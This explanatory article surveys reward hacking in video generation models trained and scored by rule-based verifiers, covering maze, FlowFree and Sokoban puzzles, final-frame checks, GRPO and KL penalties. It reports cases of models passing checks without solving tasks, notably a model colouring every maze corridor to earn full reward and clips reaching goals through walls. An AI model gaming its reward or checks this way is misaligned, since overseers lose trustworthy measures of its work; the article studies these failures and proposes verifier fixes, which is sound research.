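# Reward hacking in video generation: how rule-based checkers can be passed without solving the task

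## Generated videos as solutions, and the programs that score them

A video generation model turns a written instruction, and often a starting picture, into a short clip. Researchers now also use these models to solve puzzles. For example, a model may receive a picture of a maze and have to generate a clip of something finding the way through. A program usually scores the clip, and it can pass one that no person would accept. *V-ReasonBench* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows a clip in which a mouse passes through the solid walls of a maze and reaches the cheese in the final frame. A program that checked only that frame would accept the clip.

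When a checking program wrongly accepts a clip in a benchmark, it inflates the score. The same mistake does more damage when the program supplies the score in reinforcement learning, because training strengthens whatever scored well. The model then learns to make more of the clips that the program wrongly accepts. This is usually called reward hacking, where the reward rises during training but the model does not do the intended task.

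### From a starting picture to a chain of frames

In the basic set-up, a video model receives an image as its first frame, together with a text instruction, and generates a video. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this set-up in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) to test the company's Veo 3, which generated eight-second videos at 24 frames per second. Nobody had trained Veo 3 for the test tasks. For mazes, the instruction was to show a red circle sliding along the white corridors and stopping on a green circle. With ten attempts at each 5×5 maze, Veo 3 solved 78 percent of the mazes at least once, compared with 14 percent for its predecessor, Veo 2.

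Language models do better on many problems when they write out intermediate steps, a practice known as chain-of-thought. A video model changes a scene frame by frame, so its frames might serve as the steps of a solution. Wiedemer and colleagues called this "chain-of-frames", but the early evidence for the analogy was mixed. A month later, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* that Veo 3 was promising over short stretches but weak on long causal chains and strict geometry. They judged current video models "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own.

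"Video reasoning" also has an older meaning, which is answering questions about existing footage. *VGenST-Bench* (2026) tests this older kind of reasoning. It uses video generators only to make the test clips, then asks multimodal language models questions about them. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) distinguishes "generative visual reasoning" from this because the generated frames are themselves the answer to be graded. A program can score a multiple-choice answer by comparing it with a key, but to score an answer made of a hundred or more frames, it must first determine what they depict.

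### Maze, FlowFree and Sokoban

In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train and test a model on the three puzzles that recur in this literature.

In Maze, a marker must move or a line must grow, depending on the version, through the corridors from a start to a goal without crossing a wall. A video needs many more rules than a printed maze, whose walls stay where they are. In *VGI-Bench* (2026), a toy car drives through the maze, and the rubric requires that no wall appears, disappears or moves, that the car never jumps or duplicates itself, and that it travels to the goal and comes to a full stop there. The car may graze the outline of a wall but may not pass through to the other side.

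FlowFree starts with a grid containing pairs of coloured dots. The solver joins each pair with a path of its colour, moving between cells that share an edge. Paths may not overlap and together must fill the grid, so a path that seems to work for one colour can make another impossible to complete.

In Sokoban, a warehouse worker must move boxes onto marked target cells. The worker can push a box if the cell beyond it is free, but can never pull one. A box pushed into a corner therefore stays there, and a single careless move can make the level unsolvable.

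Two terms from *VIPER* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describe the requirements of all these tasks. The explicit target is the goal stated in the prompt ("solve the maze"). The implicit constraints are the rules that apply whether or not the prompt mentions them, such as staying out of the walls. A valid video reaches the target and respects the constraints in every frame. Most problems with automatic scoring come from the constraints, because someone has to think of each one and write it down.

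### How a rule-based verifier works

A rule-based verifier is a program that extracts the state of a puzzle or scene from a generated video and scores it by fixed rules. The process starts before any video is made, when a generator creates the puzzles.

Zhu and colleagues' generator makes a maze by carving corridors into a grid with a standard algorithm, putting the start and goal in opposite corners, and searching for the shortest path between them. For FlowFree, it draws a single path through every cell of the grid, cuts that path into one piece per colour, and keeps the two ends of each piece as the puzzle's dots. This guarantees a solution, but not a unique one. For Sokoban, it samples a level and then explores everything the worker could do in one move, two moves and so on, until all the boxes are on targets. It discards levels that the search cannot solve within a fixed limit. It stores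 each remaining puzzle with its metadata (the layout, endpoints, object positions and goal) and a working solution, which serves as the reference solution. The process needs no human labelling, so the group could make 10,000 training puzzles and 1,000 test puzzles of each kind.

The state reader is the part of the verifier that turns a generated clip's pixels into symbols, and the rules can test only what it extracts. For FlowFree, Zhu and colleagues take the average colour of each cell in the last frame. For Sokoban, they decode the clip into a list of up, down, left and right moves. To compare a maze clip with its reference, they look for pixels that changed between the first frame and the last, which should be the drawn path. Other groups use mazes that an object moves through, and they track the object. In *Wan-R1*, for example, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) place a tracker on it in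 the first frame and record its centre from then on.

In Zhu and colleagues' verifier, a maze clip succeeds if a connected path joins the two markers without crossing a wall. A FlowFree clip has to leave the dots in place, connect each colour and fill the grid. The Sokoban test is stricter because the verifier checks the moves across all frames as well as the end state. Suppose the worker stands on cell 2 of a row with a box on cell 3. If the worker moves to cell 3 and the box to cell 4, the worker has pushed the box. If the worker moves to cell 1 and the box to cell 2, the worker has pulled it, and the clip fails even if every box ends up on a target.

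A verifier can also compare the clip with a reference solution and check few or no rules. The exact-match score in *Wan-R1* does this, giving zero to any path that differs from the stored optimal path by even one step. Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026), in *Video Models Reason Early*, object that many mazes have several good routes and that a small tracking error can make a correct video fail. They accept any route that reaches the goal legally and reject clips in which the goal has drifted. Matching a reference tends to reject some valid solutions, while testing rules tends to accept some invalid ones when the list of rules is incomplete.

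The scoring program outputs a number. This can be a sparse reward (1 for full success and 0 otherwise) or a dense reward, which gives partial credit for measurable parts of a solution.

Researchers use a verifier's score as a benchmark by running the verifier on puzzles the model has not seen and reporting the share the model passes. On Zhu and colleagues' test set, Google's Veo 3.1 passed 26 percent of the mazes, 4 percent of the FlowFree puzzles and none of the Sokoban levels. Researchers also use the same kind of score as a reward in training. Wiedemer and colleagues had named training with automatic verifiers as a likely way to improve on their results, and within months several groups were doing it.

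### Training a video model on its score

Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example videos of correct solutions. Zhu and colleagues took an open model, Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, that solved none of their test puzzles, and trained it for five passes over their solution videos. It then passed 66.1 percent of the mazes, but only 2.4 percent of the FlowFree puzzles and 2.9 percent of the Sokoban levels. Five more passes raised the Maze score to 69.0 percent and barely changed the other two. One likely reason is that SFT trains the model to produce videos that resemble the examples. A path with a small gap looks almost the same as an unbroken one, so the training objective barely distinguishes them, even though only the unbroken path solves the puzzle.

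Reinforcement learning goes after correctness directly, and to see how, one needs to know roughly how these models make a video. Many of them use flow matching. In training, the developer takes a real video, x(0), and mixes it with random noise ε of the same size:

x(t) = (1 − t) · x(0) + t · ε

This mixture is the clean video at t = 0 and pure noise at t = 1. As t grows, it changes at a constant rate, ε − x(0), called the velocity. The network learns to predict the velocity from the mixture, the time t and the prompt. To make a new video, the model starts from pure noise at t = 1 and uses its predicted velocities to move back to t = 0 in a series of denoising steps. Zhu and colleagues used 20 steps in their training runs.

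Since x(t) − t · (ε − x(0)) = x(0), subtracting t times the predicted velocity from x(t) at any step gives the model's current estimate of the finished clip. Newman and colleagues did this with a larger Wan2.2 model on small mazes. After 5 of 40 steps, the pattern of motion across the maze was already 93 percent similar to that of the finished video, and later steps mostly sharpened the picture. The model therefore settles on a route from start to finish while every frame is still blurry, which is slightly at odds with the idea that it works things out one frame after another.

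This way of making videos has a drawback for reinforcement learning because the starting noise determines everything that follows. Training needs varied outputs to compare, and it needs the probability of each step in order to raise or lower it. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) solved both problems for image models by adding a little noise at every denoising step, with a correction that keeps the overall distribution of images at each step the same. This is known as converting an ordinary differential equation (ODE) to a stochastic one (SDE). Each step then becomes a draw from a bell curve, so its probability is easy to compute. *DanceGRPO* (2025) extended this kind of training to video.

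The GRPO in both names stands for group relative policy optimisation, a method that came out of work on mathematical reasoning in language models. The model makes a group of videos for a single prompt, the verifier scores each, and training reinforces those that beat the group's average. The quantity that decides how hard to push is the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

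For example, a model might generate four videos of one maze and receive a sparse reward for each. In video A, the marker follows the corridors to the goal. In B, it reaches the goal by passing through a wall that the verifier fails to check. In C and D, it never reaches the goal. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The advantages are therefore +1, +1, −1 and −1, so training reinforces the cheat in B as much as the real solution in A.

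Now suppose A also fails and only B passes. The mean drops to 0.25, the standard deviation is about 0.43, and B's advantage rises to about +1.73, while each of the others gets about −0.58. A lucky exploit therefore gets a stronger push on a hard puzzle, where honest solutions are rare, than on an easy one. This happens because the advantage is divided by the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this division gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. If all four fail, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the group.

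The advantage is computed for the whole video, and standard Flow-GRPO assigns it equally to every denoising step (Liu, He and Li, 2026, *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*). The procedure therefore cannot reward the good half of a clip while penalizing the moment at the wall.

Most set-ups add a KL penalty, a training term that grows as the model's output distribution moves away from the starting model's. In these models, it reduces to the squared difference between the new model's predictions and the starting model's. The penalty keeps the output recognizable as video and limits how far the model can change to increase its reward, but it contains no information about the puzzle.

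Zhu and colleagues sampled 16 videos per prompt and made one pass over the training set. Success, as judged by their own rules, rose from 66.1 to 72.2 percent on Maze, from 2.4 to 7.9 percent on FlowFree and from 2.9 to 6.1 percent on Sokoban. How much these gains mean depends on how good the rules are.

### Reward hacking, outcome hacking and missing reasoning

Researchers use "reward hacking" differently. *Flow-GRPO*, a paper about images, uses it to mean that the reward rises while the quality or variety of the images falls. Puzzles have a plainer standard, which is whether the model solved them, so a beautiful clip can still fail.

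*Wan-R1* presents fixed rules as the solution to reward hacking, which is too optimistic as a general claim. It argues that when a vision-language model (VLM) judge does the scoring, the generator can learn to make videos that merely look convincing, whereas comparing a tracked path with the true one reflects real performance. But in one of Zhu and colleagues' runs, without the KL penalty, the model earned the maximum maze reward under a fixed rule by colouring in every corridor.

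Outcome hacking differs from reward hacking. Li and colleagues use the term for a video that reaches the right conclusion through an erroneous process, like the mouse that reaches the cheese by going through the walls. They found it by prompting commercial models such as Veo 3.1 and Sora 2. These models weren't trained on the check, so they weren't exploiting it. They make flawed videos for other reasons, and a check that misses the flaws passes some of them. Outcome hacking becomes reward hacking when the check is used as a training reward, because training then reinforces those videos.

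Critics who say that a video model passed a test "without genuine reasoning" may mean any of three things. The first is that the result is wrong, as with the coloured-in maze, which picks out no route and passes only because the rules did not require one. The second is that the result is right but the steps are illegal, as with the mouse. The third is that every step is legal, but the model produced them from a pattern that does not carry over to other puzzles. *Wan-R1* describes SFT models this way. Trained on easy mazes, they struggle with harder ones. What they learn on regular grids does not transfer to irregular or three-dimensional layouts, and a change of visual texture often breaks them.

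A better verifier could in principle catch a wrong result or an illegal step, because both are visible in the video. It could not detect a failure to generalise from a correct clip, because that shows up only in the model's results on other puzzles. Those results also need interpreting, since a model can fail on other puzzles for more than one reason. Newman and colleagues found that success collapsed once a maze needed a route of about 12 steps. At least part of that failure came from how much the model can fit into one clip, although it looks like the limit of a memorised pattern. Accuracy on long mazes rose from 7 to 67 percent when they let the model continue from the last frame of a successful clip and used a verifier to pick out promising attempts early.

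## Checks that look only at the final frame

A final-frame check scores a generated clip from a single frame, either the last or a selected one, which takes less computation than checking more of the clip. An eight-second clip from Veo 3 has 192 frames, so the check ignores 191 of them.

V-ReasonBench, which Luo and colleagues released in November 2025, scores every clip by its final frame alone. Each of its 326 puzzles consists of an instruction, a picture of the starting state and a picture of the correct end state. Scripts generated about 90 percent of the puzzles. Scoring mostly means comparing the clip's final frame with the correct end picture. For a tic-tac-toe board, the program measures how far the pixels differ between the two, giving more weight to the region where the answer belongs, and passes the clip if the result meets a fixed threshold. For some grid puzzles it compares the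 two pictures cell by cell, and for simple images it uses a VLM.

The group gives practical reasons for checking only the last frame. Checking every step would require people to annotate the frames in between, take far more computing, and often produce noisy verdicts. With one reference picture per puzzle, the group could score 9,780 clips from six models. There is also a principled reason. If the frames of a clip are steps in a chain of reasoning, the last one is the answer, and teachers often mark exams by the answers.

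Checking only the final frame works well in an ordinary computer game, because the game doesn't allow illegal moves. If a Sokoban level ends with every box on a target, the player must have pushed the boxes there. A video model has no game enforcing the rules, so it can draw a box that slides sideways by itself. The same final frame is therefore much weaker evidence that the puzzle was solved in a generated clip than in a game.

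### How many clips pass only on their ending

In December 2025, Li and colleagues compared scores based on the final frame with scores based on the whole video. They had Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 each make one clip for each of 50 tasks from existing benchmarks. Veo 3.1 got 66 percent right when judged by the final frame and 30 percent when judged by the whole video. Sora 2's score fell from 70 to 24 percent.

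Veo 3.1 fell from 33 successful clips to 15, and Sora 2 from 35 to 12, so at least 18 of Veo's apparent successes and at least 23 of Sora's had something wrong along the way. The change in which model ranks first means little, because they are only two or three clips apart on either score. The group deliberately chose tasks in which the process matters, such as written solutions to maths problems, so these rates probably overstate the problem for video tasks in general.

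The VIPER benchmark itself is larger, with 309 items across 16 tasks that include mazes, chess, dice rolling and navigation. GPT-5, used as a VLM judge, assessed frames sampled across each clip against a detailed rubric. It checked whether at least one sampled frame showed the requested result (outcome) and whether all of them followed the rules (process). VIPER's "hacking rate" is the share of clips that pass on outcome but fail on process.

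The table gives the December 2025 results in percent. The last two columns follow from the first two by arithmetic.

| Model | Right outcome | Right outcome and valid process | Difference | Flawed share of right outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 26.6 | 7.7 | 18.9 | 71 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 27.5 | 8.1 | 19.4 | 71 |
| Seedance 1.5 | 41.1 | 9.5 | 31.6 | 77 |
| Wan 2.6 | 42.6 | 18.6 | 24.0 | 56 |
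| Veo 3.1 | 56.1 | 20.3 | 35.8 | 64 |
| Sora 2 | 47.0 | 23.3 | 23.7 | 50 |

For five of the models, the outcome score minus the combined score equals the hacking rate in the paper. For Wan 2.2, the December preprint gives a hacking rate of 27.9, which cannot be right because it exceeds the model's outcome score of 26.6. The combined score of 7.7 matches the average of the model's scores in the six subject areas, so the misprint is probably in one of the other two figures. If the outcome score should be 35.6, the share of passing videos that are flawed rises only from 71 to 78 percent. *Beyond the Last Frame* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the version that appeared at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, still gives the leading models combined scores of about 20 percent.

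Li and colleagues single out Veo 3.1 as the worst case because it has the highest hacking rate. This comparison is slightly unfair, since a model that never reaches the goal would have a hacking rate of zero. Among clips with the right outcome, Seedance 1.5 has a larger share of hacks than Veo 3.1. At least half of the clips that a pure outcome check would accept had a flawed process.

Some of those flaws are not shortcuts. Video models usually make clips of a fixed length, and a checkmate in one move takes only a second or two. The model should then hold the picture still, but Li and colleagues found that models often keep changing it. A strict last-frame check could reject a clip that solved the puzzle and then spoiled it, which is a good reason to accept the result from any sampled frame. But the same clip may then fail on process, because the rules have to hold in every sampled frame,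 and it would count towards the hacking rate even though its solution was legal. Models also redraw backgrounds and garble text, so the hacking rate includes rendering errors as well as shortcuts such as walking through walls.

The outcome scores are also not precise to the decimal place. In a separate test at the same sampling rate, the paper reports outcome scores of 59.7 for Veo 3.1 and 51.8 for Sora 2, with the same combined scores as before. Those figures would raise the hacking rates to 39.4 and 28.5. The shift is large enough to matter in a close comparison between models, but it doesn't undermine the main finding.

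Veo 3.1 still breaks the rules most of the time when its prompt states them. When Li and colleagues added the rules to its prompts, its combined score rose only from 20.3 to 22.7 percent. Its score on mazes, board games and sudoku rose more, from 20.0 to 31.3 percent, while its score on planning tasks fell slightly. Unstated rules therefore explain some of the failures on puzzles.

Scores rose much more when the group allowed eight clips per item and counted an item as solved if any one of them was fully valid. Sora 2's score went from 23.3 to 58.6 percent and Veo 3.1's from 20.3 to 43.2 percent. A model's attempts often include a valid solution, but a final-frame check can't pick it out because a flawed clip can end in the same picture as a valid one.

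Nobody had trained these six models to pass VIPER's check, so the figures don't show how far training would exploit the loophole. They do suggest that if a developer used VIPER's outcome check as the only reward for one of these models, at least half of the first clips to earn it would be flawed.

### Tasks whose ending gives the error away

Luo and colleagues knew about this weakness when they designed V-ReasonBench. They give the example of the mouse that walks through walls and still reaches the cheese. They also describe a clip of Newton's cradle, the desk toy with a row of hanging metal balls. The clip's final frame correctly shows which balls are moving and which are at rest, but earlier, after the leftmost ball drops, the whole row stays still instead of passing on the motion at once.

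They doubted that a VLM judge could solve the problem by watching the middle frames, because such judges can confuse the order of events or report steps that are missing from the video. They therefore preferred tasks where "any process error necessarily yields an incorrect terminal state". If that holds, a program only has to check the last frame.

Mazes fail this condition, as the mouse example shows, but the finished benchmark leaves them out, so the example counts against final-frame checks in general more than against V-ReasonBench's own scores. The condition is very demanding, though, and it is doubtful that all the remaining tasks meet it. Arithmetic is fairly safe because the model only has to write an answer into the picture, which leaves hardly any process to get wrong. In Block Sliding, the model has to show whether a block on a slope stays put or slides down, and a block that floats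 or jumps to the bottom ends up in the same place as one that slides. V-ReasonBench acknowledges, in a comparison that includes a Veo 3.1 clip of this task, that the intermediate transitions may look physically inconsistent.

Six graduate-level examiners reached the same verdict as the benchmark's automatic scoring about 97 percent of the time, but they too were asked to judge the final frame. Their agreement shows that the scoring judges that frame well, but not whether the frame is enough to tell if the video solved the task.

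V-ReasonBench also gives each model five attempts at a puzzle and counts the puzzle as solved if any attempt passes, so occasional wrong passes can inflate the score more. Suppose a model cannot solve a puzzle properly, but each of its clips has a 10 percent chance of ending in the right picture anyway. Over five independent attempts, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. For comparison, Sora 2 had the best average score in November 2025, at 44 percent, while Veo 3.1 scored 24 percent. Lucky endings may account for little of those averages, but a check of the last frame cannot show how much.

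Whether the group's condition holds depends on how much of what happened in the clip is still visible at the end. When the model solves a maze by drawing a line from start to goal, a line that cuts through a wall still shows the cut in the last frame, provided the line stays on the screen. In a maze with a moving mouse, the last frame shows only where the mouse stopped.

Zhu and colleagues' verifier can reasonably judge Maze and FlowFree by the paths left at the end of the clip, because an illegal path is normally still visible then. It would not detect that a path had appeared all at once or grown outwards from its middle. That is acceptable to someone who only wants a correct route, but matters more to someone who regards the frames as steps of reasoning, because a path that appears in a single frame shows no steps.

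In Sokoban, the final frame does not show how the boxes were moved. A clip with an illegal pull can end in exactly the same frame as one with only legal pushes, so reading that frame more accurately would not help a checker tell them apart.

### Comparing still pictures with motion

Outside puzzles, the end of a scene often shows even less about what led to it. *WorldReasonBench* (Wu, Cui et al., 2026) tested video models on 436 scenes from daily life, science, logic and charts. In one, a person quickly pulls away a tablecloth, and the model has to show what happens. The benchmark, released in May 2026, covers some newer models than VIPER does, including Seedance 2.0.

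The benchmark has no single correct final picture for a program to compare with. Each scene instead comes with a handful of questions about the video. Factual questions cover what is present at the start or end, and detail questions cover things like colours, counts and text. Temporal questions ask about the order of events, while reasoning questions ask about causes and physical mechanisms. A VLM answers each question from the clip, and a language model then marks the answer right or wrong. The share of right answers of each type gives four scores, which the group calls state, fidelity, process and mechanism. It combines them as follows:

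static outcome score = (state + fidelity) / 2

dynamic score = (process + mechanism) / 2

reasoning gap = static outcome score − dynamic score

A large positive gap between a model's static and dynamic scores means that it does much better on questions about how things look than on questions about how they change. Seedance 2.0, for example, scored 0.563 on state and 0.390 on fidelity, which average to a static score of about 0.477. It scored 0.317 on process and 0.366 on mechanism, which average to a dynamic score of about 0.342, so its gap is about 0.135.

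Every model the group measured this way had a positive gap. When the VLM saw four frames per second, the gap ranged from 0.090 for Sora 2's 12-second clips to 0.146 for the open model Wan2.2-14B. The models' static scores were very different, so gaps of similar size were different shares of those scores. Wan2.2-14B's dynamic score, which covers questions about change and causes, was 49 percent of its static score, compared with 72 percent for Seedance 2.0.

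This evidence is weaker than VIPER's in one respect. VIPER judges the outcome and the process of the same clip, so its hacking rate counts clips that pass on outcome but fail on process. The reasoning gap is the difference between average scores on two different sets of questions, and the questions about change may be harder. Some of the factual questions also concern the starting state, which the model received as its first frame and only had to preserve. A positive gap could therefore appear even if few clips reached the right ending by a wrong process.

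The number of frames the VLM is given also matters. Wu and colleagues repeated the test on the commercial models at two, four and eight frames per second, and the average gap shrank from 0.120 to 0.113 and then to 0.098. Part of the gap may therefore come from the judge missing events between frames. The changes were erratic for individual models. Between four and eight frames per second, the gap for Sora 2's eight-second clips rose from 0.097 to 0.146, while Wan 2.6's fell from 0.127 to 0.074. The gap varies too much with frame rate to be a sound basis for ranking models. But it stayed positive for every model at every frame rate, which is better evidence that judging from still pictures overstates how well these models perform.

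The group's headline score partly accounts for this by multiplying a model's overall accuracy on the questions, raised to the power 0.8, by its dynamic score, raised to the power 0.2. The penalty is mild. On a shared set of 80 scenes, Wan2.2-14B's dynamic score was 57 percent of its accuracy, and the formula lowered its result from 19.6 to 17.5. For Seedance 2.0, the dynamic score was 84 percent of accuracy, and the result dropped from 41.2 to 39.8.

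Wu and colleagues compared the resulting ranking with one based on about 6,000 expert preferences between pairs of clips. The rank correlation was 0.955 for the headline score, 0.927 for accuracy alone and 0.827 for the dynamic score alone. The ranking has only 11 entries, so the difference between the first two correlations amounts to a few models moving by a place or two, which is weak evidence for the exact weighting. The experts also scored how good the clips looked, so close agreement with them doesn't prove that a score detects invalid processes.

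## Missing rules: a maze reward earned by colouring every corridor

A verifier can read a clip correctly and still reward a bad solution if the rule against that solution is missing. In the clearest published case, Zhu and colleagues' model earned the maximum maze reward by colouring every corridor instead of drawing a route.

### Connectivity times wall consistency

Their reward for a maze clip is the product of two scores:

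maze reward = connectivity × wall consistency

Connectivity measures how fully the coloured path connects the start to the goal, and wall consistency falls when the path crosses walls. The paper defines both only in words, so the examples below assume that each score runs from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 when the clip fully meets the requirement.

Multiplying the two scores closes two loopholes that averaging them would leave open. With an average, a clip in which nothing happens would earn 0.5 because it crosses no walls. A straight line from start to goal through every wall in between would also earn about 0.5 because it connects the two markers. With the product, both clips get roughly zero. Zhu and colleagues chose the product because it gives high scores only to clips that do well on both counts, which separates good clips from bad ones more sharply within a group. In an earlier draft, their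 stated reason was that the product discourages connected paths that break the maze's constraints.

The product reaches its maximum whenever both scores are 1, and neither score depends on how much of the maze the model has coloured.

### What the model did without a KL penalty

Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of the KL penalty by comparing two training runs that started from the same SFT checkpoint and used the same reward, prompts, group size and number of denoising steps. One run used the usual penalty weight of 0.04, and the other had no penalty. In the example they show from early in the run without a penalty, the walls are intact and colour fills every corridor. The clip earns the maximum reward because the colour connects the start to the goal without crossing a wall.

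The SFT checkpoint already passed 66.1 percent of the test mazes, so there were many genuine solutions to reinforce. But colouring every corridor is easier than drawing the right route because it requires no search. The same strategy passes every maze, since the generator makes only connected ones. If failed clips earned nothing, a model that drew the right route two times out of three would average a reward of about 0.67, while one that always filled the corridors would average 1.

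GRPO gives extra weight to rare successes, which could speed up the switch. In a group of 16 videos, one coloured-in maze among fifteen failures has an advantage of about +3.87. Joint training with FlowFree may also have helped, since filling the grid earns credit there. These explanations follow from the training design, but the paper doesn't test them.

The only evidence for the behaviour is one picture. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many clips looked like this, whether the behaviour lasted, or the success rate of the run without a penalty. Their earlier draft has the same picture and an empty appendix section on the KL penalty, which the later version fills with a description of the comparison but no measurements. In the draft, they also explain that they report no error bars because running the model once for evaluation takes more than 24 hours of GPU time. One example is enough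 to show that the reward accepts a coloured-in maze and that training can produce one, but not how often this happens.

### A small maze, scored in two ways

A made-up 4×4 maze shows how far this reward can differ from the quality of the solution. Zhu and colleagues draw each opening between neighbouring cells as a corridor cell. Standard carving algorithms connect the 16 cells with 15 openings, leaving exactly one route between any two cells, so the picture has 16 + 15 = 31 walkable units. If the route between opposite corners takes six moves, the fewest possible, it covers seven cells and six openings, or 13 units.

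If the model colours all 31 units, connectivity is 1 and wall consistency is 1, so the reward is 1 × 1 = 1.

Comparing the same picture with the reference solution gives a very different result. Precision is the share of the coloured area that belongs to the reference route, recall is the share of the reference route that the model coloured, and F1 combines the two:

precision = 13 / 31 ≈ 0.42

recall = 13 / 13 = 1

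F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.59

The table compares this with three other clips of the same maze.

| What the model colours | Maze reward | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 13-unit route | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The route and a 4-unit dead end | 1 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| All 31 units | 1 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| The first 7 units of the route | below 1 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

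The half-finished route has a higher F1 than the coloured-in maze but earns a lower reward. This mismatch can grow with the size of the maze. In a 10×10 maze of this kind, the most direct possible route covers 37 of the 199 walkable units. With that route as the solution, colouring every unit would give a precision of 0.19 and an F1 of 0.31, but would still earn a reward of 1.

A maze with every corridor coloured also passes the success test that Zhu and colleagues use, because it contains a connected path that crosses no wall. The exploit would therefore raise the reported success rate along with the reward. Replacing the dense reward with a sparse one based on the same test would not prevent the exploit.

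The pixel-level precision and recall figures offer some protection against misreading the main result. In the run with the penalty, precision on the test mazes rose from 80.2 to 82.1 percent and recall from 83.0 to 86.9 percent. A model that coloured every corridor would have nearly perfect recall and much lower precision, so the trained model must mostly be drawing routes. The averages could still hide a few coloured-in mazes. If precision fell from 80 to 20 percent in 2 percent of the clips, the average would drop by only 1.2 points, which improvements elsewhere could easily offset.

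### Rules that would have caught it

Limiting the path's length is the easiest fix, because the generator already stores the shortest path. A verifier could reject any clip that colours more than, say, 1.2 times the area of the reference route. In the 4×4 maze the limit would be 15.6 units, so both the coloured-in maze and the route with a dead end attached would fail. However, in a maze with several routes, a tight limit would also reject legal detours.

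A rule against branching avoids that problem. On a single route, each coloured unit has two coloured neighbours, except the start and the goal, which have one. A coloured-in maze breaks this pattern at its junctions and dead ends. The rule accepts a legal detour. However, it needs a reliable state reader, because a few stray coloured pixels could look like a branch and make a good clip fail.

A limit on the width of the path is weaker. It would catch corridors painted from wall to wall if the route is supposed to be a thin line, but a model could still pass the check by tracing a thin line down every corridor.

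*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a length rule in a text version of the task. The model receives a 17×17 maze as a string of symbols and answers with a list of moves. The reward depends on whether the list is well formed, how close the path ends to the goal, and how long the path is compared with the shortest one. Only a shortest path earns the full reward of 1, so a path that wanders before reaching the goal scores less.

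The text format also imposes a rule that a picture does not, because a list of moves describes a single walk, which can't go down two corridors at once. A walk that visited every cell of the 4×4 maze above and finished at the goal would need at least 24 moves instead of six, so it would score lower under the length rule. When the answer is a drawing, someone has to write the single-path requirement into the verifier.

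### What the KL penalty can and cannot do

Zhu and colleagues left their reward unchanged and relied on the KL penalty. They describe the problem mainly as one of image quality, in which the model makes "visually implausible patterns" that satisfy parts of the verifier. This understates the problem, because their own example earned the full reward. A maze with every corridor coloured could also look sharp and clean without being solved.

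Training minimises the policy loss, which falls as the model makes more high-scoring clips, plus 0.04 times this term:

KL term = average over denoising steps of ‖μ − μ_ref‖² / (2Dσ²)

Here μ is the average next state that the model predicts at a denoising step, and μ_ref is the SFT checkpoint's prediction from the same starting point. D is the number of values in the video's compressed form, and σ² is the variance of the noise added at that step. If the SFT checkpoint rarely colours in a whole maze, a model that does so must make quite different predictions, so the term grows. This penalises the coloured-in maze, but its reward is still 1, the same as for a perfect route.

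A short derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) helps to show what follows. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. Setting the derivative to zero for each possible output y, with the probabilities adding up to 1, gives the best achievable model:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y) / β)

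Here π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model produces y, π*(y) is its probability after ideal training, and R(y) is its reward. Ideal training multiplies the probabilities of two outputs with the same reward by the same factor, so the ratio between them does not change.

This reward works well on an easy maze. If the starting model draws the right route in 60 percent of its clips and colours every corridor in 0.01 percent, right routes outnumber coloured-in mazes by 6,000 to 1, and they still do after training.

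By the same formula, the penalty gives little protection on a hard maze. Suppose the starting model finds the route in 0.1 percent of its clips, colours everything in another 0.1 percent, and earns nothing for the rest. With β = 0.1, the factor exp(1/β) is about 22,000. Each kind of successful clip then rises to about 49 percent of the total, so half of the apparent successes are coloured-in mazes. Real training differs from this calculation because it stops before reaching the ideal, and what the model learns on one maze affects the others. The weight of 0.04 also can't be put directly into the formula, since Zhu and colleagues normalise both the rewards and the KL term. But the penalty's protection still depends on how often the starting model produces the exploit and how often it finds the real solution.

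*ARMOR* (2026) describes the same weakness in language models. The usual penalty applies when a model produces outputs that were unlikely under the reference model, but not when it abandons likely ones. A model can therefore collapse onto a few shortcuts with little penalty if the reference model already used them.

Most measurements of KL penalties as a defence come from image generation, where the main concern is picture quality. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu and colleagues found that a suitable penalty slowed early training, but the model eventually reached the same reward as a run without the penalty and produced better images. *GARDO* (2025) found that a model trained without the penalty scored well on its training reward but poorly on measures it had not been trained on. To address this, it applies a strong penalty mainly to samples whose reward is uncertain. That may help little with a fixed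 rule, because the rule gives a coloured-in maze full marks every time. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) also found that a moderate penalty reduced reward hacking early in training, without lowering any of the final rewards.

In a test by *UniGRPO* (2026), a standard KL penalty strong enough to noticeably lower the training reward still did not prevent grid-like artefacts, which appeared in the images by training step 250. *UniGRPO* attributes this to the division by σ², which makes the penalty very small at steps with a lot of added noise. Removing that weighting and penalising differences in predicted velocity equally at every step gave stable training and realistic images.

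This matters for the maze because Zhu and colleagues' formula contains the same division. To save time, they also train on only the first 10 of the 20 denoising steps, when the video is noisiest and its overall layout takes shape. The penalty may therefore be weakest while the model is forming the route. They report no such failure at a weight of 0.04, but they tested no other weight except zero.

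### Why *Wan-R1* did not collapse

In *Wan-R1*, Liu and colleagues also removed the KL penalty from maze training, without dramatic effect. Their model reached the goal in 75.0 percent of the regular mazes at every penalty weight they tried. The main difference was in step deviation, which measures how much longer the path is than the best one, relative to its length.

| Penalty weight | Reached the goal (%) | Exact match with the best path (%) | Step deviation |
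|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0 | 62.5 | 6.7 |
| 0.04 (default) | 75.0 | 61.1 | 5.2 |
| 0.1 | 75.0 | 66.7 | 3.7 |

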